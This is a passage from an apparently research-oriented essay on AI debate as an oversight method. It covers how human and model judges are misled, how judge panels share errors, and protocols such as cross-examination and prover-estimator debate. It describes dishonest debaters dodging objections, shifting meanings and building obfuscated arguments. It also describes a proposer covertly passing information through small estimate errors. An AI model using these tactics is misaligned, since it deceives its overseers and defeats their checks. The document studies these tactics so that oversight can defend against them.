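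The norm behind this is that judges compare plans by multiplying the size of each harm by its probability. One judge in the published collection *Judge Philosophies* asks for "terminalized impacts", meaning that debaters should follow each consequence through to the final harm. Multiplying is sensible when people can estimate the probabilities. But suppose a plan would certainly save 100,000 lives, and its opponents describe six steps from the plan to a war that would kill a billion people. If each step has a 20% chance of following from the one before, the expected loss is 64,000 lives and the plan is worth adopting. At 25% per step, the expected loss is about 244,000 lives and the plan isn't worth adopting. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between 20% and 25%, which no judge can detect for events like these.

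The debaters also have an incentive to choose the worst outcome available, because a bigger catastrophe can make up for a weaker chain of reasoning. Unlike a sound reductio, the argument doesn't need every step to follow.

The Ethos coach suggests replying either that the war is very unlikely or that the plan would make war less likely, for example because ending the starvation would make China less desperate. The second reply may win the round, but it answers one speculative chain of events with another, and the judge can't check either one.

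Some judges ask for better support. The same judge who wants final harms also wants "well-warranted link stories", meaning a reason for each step, when a team predicts political consequences. This is a better standard than the size of the harm alone, but there is no good evidence of how much it changes what debaters say. A judge could also refuse to consider consequences below some probability, but debaters would then argue about whether their predicted chain of events was likely enough to count.

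### Technical and trick arguments

In Lincoln-Douglas debate, a trick is a short argument, often hidden in a list of definitions, that would decide the round regardless of the motion's merits. For example, the motion might be that governments ought to ban a drug. The debater supporting it could mention in passing that "ought to" means "can be expected to", and later show that most governments are expected to ban the drug. If the opponent misses the definition, a blank-slate judge has to treat it as agreed.

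In policy debate, a team can run a kritik, an argument that attacks its opponents' assumptions or mindset. This can be a substantial criticism, but *Policy debate* notes that teams sometimes use it as a reason to reject the other side's whole case without evaluating the policy. In an AI debate, a similar rule would let a critic win by showing that the proposer reasoned badly, even if the proposer's answer was correct.

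Individual judges try to discourage tricks by publishing statements of what they will and won't vote for. These statements probably deter the debaters who read them from using tricks on those judges, but debaters can also use them to learn exactly what to aim for and save their tricks for judges who accept them. No studies seem to count trick arguments before and after judges stop accepting them. Corbit (2017), a dissertation on how college debate is judged, reports that many scholars over the past half-century have concluded that the activity excludes outsiders and no longer educates its participants, so any reforms tried during that time did not end the complaints.

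The lay judges in Barnes and McPartlon's study were instructed to accept or reject a claim as an ordinary educated person would, even if no debater had refuted it. This instruction would stop many tricks, because judges would reject a hidden definition of "ought" or a claim about a war over jellyfish as implausible.

The drawback is that the judge's own beliefs can affect the decision again. This is a bigger problem for oversight than for tournaments, because we want debate to help when the AI knows something the judge doesn't. In those cases, a correct answer may seem implausible to an ordinary educated person. A safer rule for AI debate would let the judge give an unanswered claim no weight until someone supports it, but would not let the judge reject it just for being surprising.

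### Language models as judges of speeches

Early language models had trouble judging whole debates. *Debatrix (2024)* describes a system that analysed British Parliamentary debates one speech at a time. It judged all the debates without severe bias, which the simpler methods in the same test could hardly do.

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people on a simpler task. The study used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, some by expert debaters and others by older computer systems. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 for how well it supported its side.

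Some models agreed with individual human raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like people did, although o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did relatively poorly. The models gave lower scores than people did, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B, one of the best judges, gave speeches by human experts about 4, as people did, but it gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. A developer who replaces human judges with a model should therefore not assume that a 3 from the model means the same as a 3 from a person.

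The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and all five model judges rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result could partly reflect a preference that language models share, even though some of the judges came from other developers. There is also some supporting evidence from people. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that competes in full policy debates using a large collection of debaters' evidence, and reports that expert coaches preferred its arguments and cases to the alternatives.

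Neither result shows that a model can judge an oversight debate. The speeches in Sternlicht and colleagues' study had no replies, so the judges never had to decide between an accusation and a counter-accusation. The human scores measured how good a speech was, not whether its claims were true. Testing whether a judge can tell which claims are true requires questions with known answers, as in Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

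### When AI argues against champions

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who each held text conversations with members of the public and tried to change their views on British policy. Several AI models had the same task. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

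The debaters raised agreement with the policies by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI models raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't clearly help.

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

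Volume is probably not the whole explanation. In the study, the coached debaters made only about five factual claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12. The researchers also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

People were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

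These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. In a debate, the other side could point out the false claims, but it would have 37 claims to answer, the same problem that fast delivery creates in policy debate. A word limit, which Kenton and colleagues also needed in training, gives the judge fewer claims to consider, but the opponent may still not have room to refute them all.

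## Choosing a judge that checks accusations

The judge of a debate can be a person, a language model or a panel of either. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between them, because a judge who believes every critic will score well while the critic is honest but badly once training has taught it to lie. The designer needs to know how each candidate judge behaves when an accusation is false, or when one side's style hides the weakness of its case. Several recent experiments help show this because they used questions with known answers.

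### Human judges under rhetorical pressure

For their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues built 68 debates from four stories. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four techniques: fallacies, jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stay close to the first thing they hear. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without reading the story.

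Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a technique from the second speaker to the first had about twice that effect, raising the first speaker's share of the votes from 50% to 67%.

No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but the study was too small to distinguish between them, so it can't help a designer decide whether to worry more about jargon or long speeches.

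The researchers screened the altered debates with six AI models. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain debate, so nobody pointed out the fallacies. Both choices probably exaggerate the overall effect. But the test was mild in one respect, because the debaters had instructions not to invent facts.

Only one side ever used a technique, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when both do. The effects might cancel out, or the judge might find it harder to see who is right. This case matters most for mirrored accusations, and a designer will have to test it separately.

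The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they named it after giving their verdict, and people may find more bias in a side they have already rejected. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on things like motive were right 46% of the time. A future experiment could test whether telling judges to look for physical evidence makes them more accurate, since the stories with clear physical evidence may just have been easier.

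### What people gain from a debate

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 with the same instructions and no rhetorical handicap. They debated factual questions, such as whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft.

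Accuracy rose with debate from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. But the percentages imply a group of only about 90 people, and in a group that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. A group that starts below 50% can also improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. The evidence is stronger in a larger pool, which adds people who read a debate before discussing it with others. They were right 61.3% of the time.

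Confidence was a useful signal. When people in this pool put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and discard the rest, but trained debaters might learn to make judges confident in wrong verdicts.

The two studies are compatible. Non-experts can learn from a debate between evenly matched AI systems, and one-sided rhetoric can still mislead them. The 8.6-point shift is about half the 16-point gain, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

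### Judges who already trust the proposer

People who oversee a capable model will usually know that it tends to be right, and this can make them worse at noticing when it isn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also got a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer.

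Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

The participants' research also made them surer of GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. Someone who weighs evidence well should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as evidence comes in. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and experts thought just 39% of its suggestions on those 12 would help a non-expert find the mistake. The questions may have been too hard to check in 20 minutes.

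An earlier experiment by the same researchers came a little closer to debate. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. This is weak evidence against debate, because the arguments had no rebuttals and the model is very old. But it shows that a human judge can appear fairly accurate without improving on the system they oversee.

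Recchia and colleagues suspect that a similar habit explains some earlier successes. In a 2022 study, people working with a language model scored higher on a test of factual knowledge than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. One explanation is that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy raises the score without anyone catching the model in a mistake. Designers should therefore compare a judge with the rule of always accepting the proposer's answer.

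### Model judges that check and model judges that copy

A critic gives the judge a reason to look for mistakes, which should counteract too much trust in the proposer, but the judge may then trust the critic too much. Elasky and colleagues checked for this in their five pairings by reviewing transcripts to see whether the judge worked through the problem itself or only summarised what the debaters had said.

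| Debater and judge | Did debate help? | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, but not in the other two, the critic was also better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. When the researchers left out the rebuttals, the last judge's checking fell more steeply, from 61% to 25%.

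These checking rates are less reassuring than they look, because the reviewers calculated them only for verdicts that turned out to be right, so they don't show what the judge did when the critic misled it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' later account (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), provides some of that evidence. The first judge in the table, which checked 98% of the time, had a recall (the share of a given kind of answer that the judge labels correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of the fall must come from the questions, since critics make more mistakes on hard ones. But the researchers think the judge was mostly "rubber stamping", even though it was instructed to verify the solution for itself.

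Copying a better-informed critic works well while the critic is honest, and this critic had little reason to lie, since it was free to agree with the proposer and nobody had trained it on the verdicts. One reader objected that the set-up was closer to a grader with extra help than to an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it wasn't adversarial and said they hoped to test competitive versions under training. Their results show that these judges can use an honest critic, but not that they could withstand one rewarded for winning.

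Every judge in these experiments also came from the same model family as its critic. This may help the judge follow the critic's reasoning, but it may also give both the same blind spots. Another reader suggested pairing judges with critics from other families, which would be a sensible addition to any test.

The later account includes mathematics problems on which, for the gpt-oss judge, debate only undid the harm caused by the proposer's defence of its answer. The researchers scored judges on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw the answer with no arguments, 0.68 after reading the proposer's defence, and 0.75 after a full debate. Comparing debate only with the defence would miss that debate was no better than showing the judge no arguments.

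Besides GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues tested three other commercial models as judges. Debate made no clear difference to the accuracy of these three because they already knew most of the answers. With debate, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%, no better than guessing, so debate can make a weak judge less accurate. Weakness also matters in training, where Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge gained more from an extra round of debate but was easier to exploit.

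### Who speaks first and last

A judge can also favour a debater because of speaking order. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 moral and political questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six match-ups. The second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word.

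The researchers also ran simultaneous debates, where each side writes its argument for a round before seeing the other's. The judge can then read the same debate twice, with the two sides printed in opposite orders, and the designer can average the verdicts. Debates with turns don't allow this, because the second speaker's replies would appear before the arguments they answer. In a simultaneous debate, however, neither side can reply to an accusation made in the last round.

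Liu and colleagues found an advantage for the first speaker instead. Their human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the two in which the innocent suspect's accuser spoke first may just have been harder. Tournament judges tend to favour the last team. Since the favoured position varies, a designer should measure the effect of speaking order for the judge and format in question.

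Swapping the order is also an easy way to screen model judges, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of answers in both orders. Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of the pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. Even the best models they tested were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, and people were inconsistent on about a third. Having a model write down its criteria before comparing the answers reduced the inconsistency by 16%.

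A judge that fails this test is unreliable, but a judge that always believes the critic would pass it.

### When more judges help

Pooling verdicts can make matters worse when judges share their mistakes. Suppose nine jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right. A majority vote is then right about 73% of the time. But if a misleading argument lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, less often than a single juror. *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026) argues that capable debaters can steer a debate towards questions that people tend to get wrong, and that a jury whose members share a bias may amplify the error.

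Model judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

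The panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main test, and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed on the main test, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable interpretations that most people didn't share. By the same measure, human annotators were much more independent of each other than the models.

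Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops and estimates that its 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. This panel did beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds didn't remove the shared errors.

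A few judges from different families are therefore better value than many versions of one model. But none of these three panels judged debates, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Training debaters against a panel rewards them for exploiting errors that most of its members share, so the panel may be equivalent to even fewer independent votes by the end of training.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' verdicts on debates into majority votes, which were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges got more weight. This is only slightly better than the 61.3% for individuals in the larger pool. Discussion didn't help, as people who had read a debate were right 63.0% of the time before talking it over and 62.2% afterwards.

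In the model panels, the researchers told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one, with one side always ahead by a single judge. Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to discuss the case until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Without that requirement, discussion made little difference to accuracy, but judges in the minority still changed their minds three times as often as judges in the majority. Those who were right changed their minds 26% of the time, compared with 18% for those who were wrong. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven didn't reliably improve any of the methods.

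Discussion did help panels of seven judges that combined different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%. In those panels, minority judges who were wrong changed their minds more often than those who were right. The judges' instructions also included varied demographic descriptions, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models. The instructions also told judges to hold their beliefs, which may explain some of their reluctance to change their minds.

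A designer who uses a panel should collect the votes before any discussion and not require agreement. There is little evidence beyond that. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion among human raters as open questions.

### Planning for errors that every judge makes

In a post on systematic human error, UK AISI sketches a debate that would tolerate some of the mistakes that a jury can't correct. The design assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. After seeing the question under debate, the critic chooses a set of smaller questions, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and may replace the human judge's answers to them with any answers it likes. The proposer can then win only with an argument that still holds after these replacements.

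Suppose ε is 1%, and a proposer argues that a program is safe. The critic wins if the argument depends on one human judgement about one part of the code, because the critic can replace that judgement. The proposer wins if it has several separate ways to show that the program is safe and the critic can't block them all within its 1%. The rule protects the verdict from human error by letting the critic defeat correct answers that have too little support.

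Allowing the critic to replace fewer than 1% of all answers may let it win too often. One commenter pointed out that the questions relevant to any particular debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. The critic might therefore be able to replace every relevant answer and still stay under the limit.

The fraction also depends on which questions we count. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters might steer most of their debates to those questions. Developers can at least see which questions debates end on and test their judges on those. The proposal is a theoretical sketch, but this advice applies to any judge.

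### A test to run before choosing a judge

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking two things before using debate: whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. A judge can pass the second check by copying an honest critic, so the test should also include a dishonest one. The test questions need to come from the intended subject and have answers the designer knows, and the proposer should answer about half of them correctly.

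1. Show each candidate judge the answers without any arguments, and record how many it labels correctly. Compare this with the score for accepting every answer.
2. Have the critic label the same answers as honestly as it can. If it does no better than the judge, debate probably won't help.
3. Show the judge the answers with the critic's honest assessments.
4. Replace these with a critic that attacks every answer. Make some of its accusations specific enough to check and others vague.
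5. Record what the judge actually does, such as which lines of a document it opens or which tests it runs. Don't rely on its own description of what it checked.
6. Repeat a sample with the speaking order reversed, or with the two sides printed in the opposite order if they write simultaneously.
7. Take a set of plain debates and add an unsupported accusation to the side that is right, to the side that is wrong, and to both.

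The last step tests mutual accusation, which Liu and colleagues' design left out. If the judge is as accurate when both sides accuse each other as when neither does, the accusations only waste its time. If accuracy falls, they are preventing the judge from using information it would otherwise have used.

The table gives invented results for two judges, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

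| Condition | Judge A's accuracy | Judge B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 70% | 65% |
| With an honest critic | 90% | 84% |
| With a critic that attacks every answer | 52% | 78% |

Judge A does better in the first two conditions, but mostly copies the critic. Judge B is the better choice for training, because the critic will learn to attack whenever attacking wins. Judge A might still be acceptable to someone who uses an honest critic to help with verdicts and never trains the critic on the results.

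The test needs a reasonable number of false accusations to be informative. If a judge accepts 25 out of 100, the true rate at which it accepts false accusations is plausibly between about 18% and 34%. If it accepts 5 out of 20, the range is about 11% to 47%, which is too wide to distinguish a good judge from a bad one.

A designer should look separately at the accusations that the judge could have checked. If the judge believes vague accusations but catches false ones that cite a particular line, the designer may be able to keep it and require critics to be specific. If the judge believes both kinds, the designer needs a different judge.

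## Writing rules that fix the claim and make accusations checkable

A judge can check little if the debaters never say anything specific. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes this problem in experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, in which people debated physics questions before a judge who didn't know the answers. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same.) The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

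### How dishonest debaters dodged questions

At first the debaters could write whatever they liked, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably tell who was right. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides tended to repeat the strongest part of their case.

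Dishonest debaters could also mislead the judge by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true statements that pointed to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked the dishonest case than when they presented one of their own. The researchers therefore changed the rules so that both sides wrote at the same time, each presenting its own case and attacking the other's.

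The team mostly tested the debates on itself and changed the rules as it went. Its reports are good evidence that these tricks exist, but not of how often they work.

### Narrowing the debate to one claim

Under the new rules, each debater supports its side with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. The other debater concedes or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and so on until the debaters reach a limit or have nothing left to contest. The judge decides only the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

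A debater can no longer ignore an objection, but it can still exploit ambiguous words. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10: three up to 5, and two between 5 and 10. There are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both parts are true but they count 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second part is false. The debater can wait for the opponent's objection, then choose the meaning that answers it.

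A debater can shift their claim by changing what a term means partway through the debate. In the physics debates, this happened with phrases like "the iceberg", which might or might not include the air trapped inside. Each argument was limited to 250 characters, too few to define every term. Honest debaters were ambiguous too, so the judge couldn't simply rule against anyone who was ambiguous.

### Cross-examination

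Barnes and colleagues solved this by letting a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy has access to the debate only up to the disputed statement, so its answers can't depend on which part of the argument is under attack. If it answers that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count, and if it answers that 5 is included, the honest debater attacks the addition. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

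This is easy to do with a language model, because developers can run the same model again with the later messages removed. It is harder with people, so the researchers proposed a version with teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room. If a debater seems to have changed their meaning, the debater's absent partner reads the debate up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then tries to guess which answer came from the absent partner, and the challenger's team wins the debate if the guess is correct.

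One reader noticed that this would reward false accusations. A team that expects to lose should always make the challenge, because a blind guess is right half the time. The researchers hadn't tested the team version, though cross-examination in general seemed to help in several practical examples.

They noticed a similar incentive in the rest of their rules. A debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has a better chance than that, even a false one. They also told judges to assume that one debater was completely honest, and to rule against anyone they caught lying. They acknowledge that this may not work well in training, because a model that lies less than its opponent might get no credit for it. If both debaters make false accusations, the judge can't use the rule to choose between them.

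### Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination helps an honest debater who knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side could locate.

For example, a computer can quickly prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some number X and none above X (apart from 1 and itself). Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but they may have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be impractical.

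A general way for a debater to defend a false claim F is to pick another claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and assert both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false, but if A is hard to settle, nobody knows which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, which gives four claims with one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false. An opponent who follows one branch at random will find the false one one time in 1,024.

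When an argument is obfuscated, the honest debater can say only that it contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and in both cases any step the judge checks will almost certainly be fine. This undermines the advice to ignore vague accusations, because a true accusation may have to be vague.

Barnes had this experience when she played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Arguing the honest side, she knew that the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she still couldn't find the mistake in a dishonest argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed.

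A judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are often long too. The researchers mapped out one honest argument and reached about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. They hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so some flaws may have been easier to find than they seemed. Still, the problem has been influential, and Buhl and colleagues treat it as the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that a full examination of the argument would give.

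### Writing out every step

To avoid obfuscation, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the proposer to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

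One example is an AI reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study. The proposer wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, the critic wins.

A critic facing a correct argument risks little by making a false objection. It also has little reason to make one, because it has to name the step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

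The main assumption is that the proposer can write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be infeasible even when the AI's own reasoning is short. For example, if the length of the human-checkable version grows with the square of the AI's reasoning, 10,000 steps become 100 million. The debaters must also predict human judgements, and small changes in those judgements must not change the result too much. This sensitivity is measured by a number K, such that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than K percentage points.

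When human judgements vary, the protocol guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be correct about 98% of the time. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with K equal to 1, the published formula still requires about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. A practical version could therefore offer only a much weaker guarantee.

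Even when the verdict is right, this protocol doesn't control everything a debater communicates. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows that a proposer can convey information unrelated to the question through errors in its estimates that are small enough for the judge to tolerate. Each estimate reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the proposer can still win. Holland, Zhu and Xue, who wrote the paper, suggest checking for errors that persist over several rounds. In a debate in ordinary language, a debater could similarly choose accurate facts that make its opponent look dishonest, and a rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this.

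### Estimating where the flaw might be

If the full argument is too long to write out, the debaters can explore only part of it, and obfuscation becomes possible again. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by no longer asking the critic to find the flaw. The critic, which they call the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

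1. The proposer, or prover, breaks its claim into a few smaller claims.
2. The critic gives a probability for every combination of true and false answers to them.
3. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That claim becomes the subject of the next round.
5. In the last round, the judge compares the critic's probability with a human answer.

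In each round, the proposer predicts whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. If the prediction is right, the proposer earns more the further that probability is from the answer it is compared with. In the earlier rounds, that answer comes from the critic's own probabilities for the smaller claims, so the proposer is testing whether the critic is consistent.

Suppose the proposer divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The critic can give each part a 90% chance of being true while saying that exactly one is false, and so that the whole claim is false. The proposer will probably pick a true part, so the critic's probability for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If the proposer hides the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point, so the proposer gains very little from an obfuscated argument. The critic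 can express a vague suspicion as a probability without pretending to know where the mistake is.

The reward needs to depend on the size of the error because, as Barnes and Christiano noticed, a debater can win by exaggerating if only victories count. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, then 98% of the time it will turn out to be true, and a debater who said 99.99% will look better than one who said 98%. They proposed a scoring rule that penalises rare, confident mistakes heavily enough for the honest estimate to score better on average.

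A dishonest critic could attack a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts. The guarantee for an honest proposer therefore requires that the proposer can answer every smaller question and that the argument is stable, meaning its conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts are slightly wrong. The protocol is cautious and may reject a correct argument that is unstable.

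The guarantee for an honest critic holds only on average across questions, and the critic's best strategy may depend on what the proposer does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. For training, they recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer. The proposer should also use only a few parts per round, because the bound on the critic's computation contains a factor that reaches about a billion with ten parts.

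Anyone using this protocol should work from the July 2026 version. The original June 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem.

### Limiting how fragile an argument can be

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. If the critic shows that the proposer's argument is too fragile, the proposer loses. Otherwise, the critic picks one part of the argument at random, and the debate continues on that part.

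Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so the proposer has mislabelled at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding a mislabelled one. More generally, when a proposer says that two thirds of the papers support a false claim, at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabelled, so the critic's chance is at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

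Suppose the proposer says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single error would overturn the majority, but checking one paper at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The critic would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under these rules, the critic can object that the argument is too fragile, and the proposer loses without anyone reading a paper.

Li and colleagues measure fragility with fractional block sensitivity (ρ), a quantity from complexity theory. Each part of the argument gets a weight of zero or more. If changing the answers to all the parts in a set would overturn the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight for the whole argument that meets this condition.

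In the first example, overturning the majority takes at least 17 of the 66 papers, so each of the 66 needs a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the second example, any one of the 50 papers is enough, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the critic picks parts of a false argument in proportion to their weights, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part.

The designer sets a limit on ρ in advance. If a part is still too hard for the judge, the proposer breaks it down in the next round under the same limit. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ^d, with ρ at its limit. With a limit of 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, so the developers would need to run the debate about 4,700 times to have a 99% chance of catching the error. Checking everything instead would take about 9.5 billion judgements with 99 parts at every level.

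With enough repetitions, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, the best choice whatever the other side does. An honest proposer always wins if it has a sturdy enough argument and can answer every part of it. An honest critic doesn't have to know which part is false or anticipate the proposer's tactics. These guarantees hold for each question, not just on average.

The size of the reward gap also matters for training. In the five-round example, a proposer wins every debate if it is right, but might win 1,023 out of 1,024 if it is wrong. The reward gap could then be as small as 0.1 percentage points, so training might need a great many debates to detect it.

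Li and colleagues also prove that this burden is hard to avoid. If every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking questions must ask a number of them at least proportional to ρ^d.

A limit on fragility will sometimes reject correct answers. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the proposer is right but loses unless it finds a different argument. Developers should therefore treat a loss as "not established", rather than as evidence that the claim is false.

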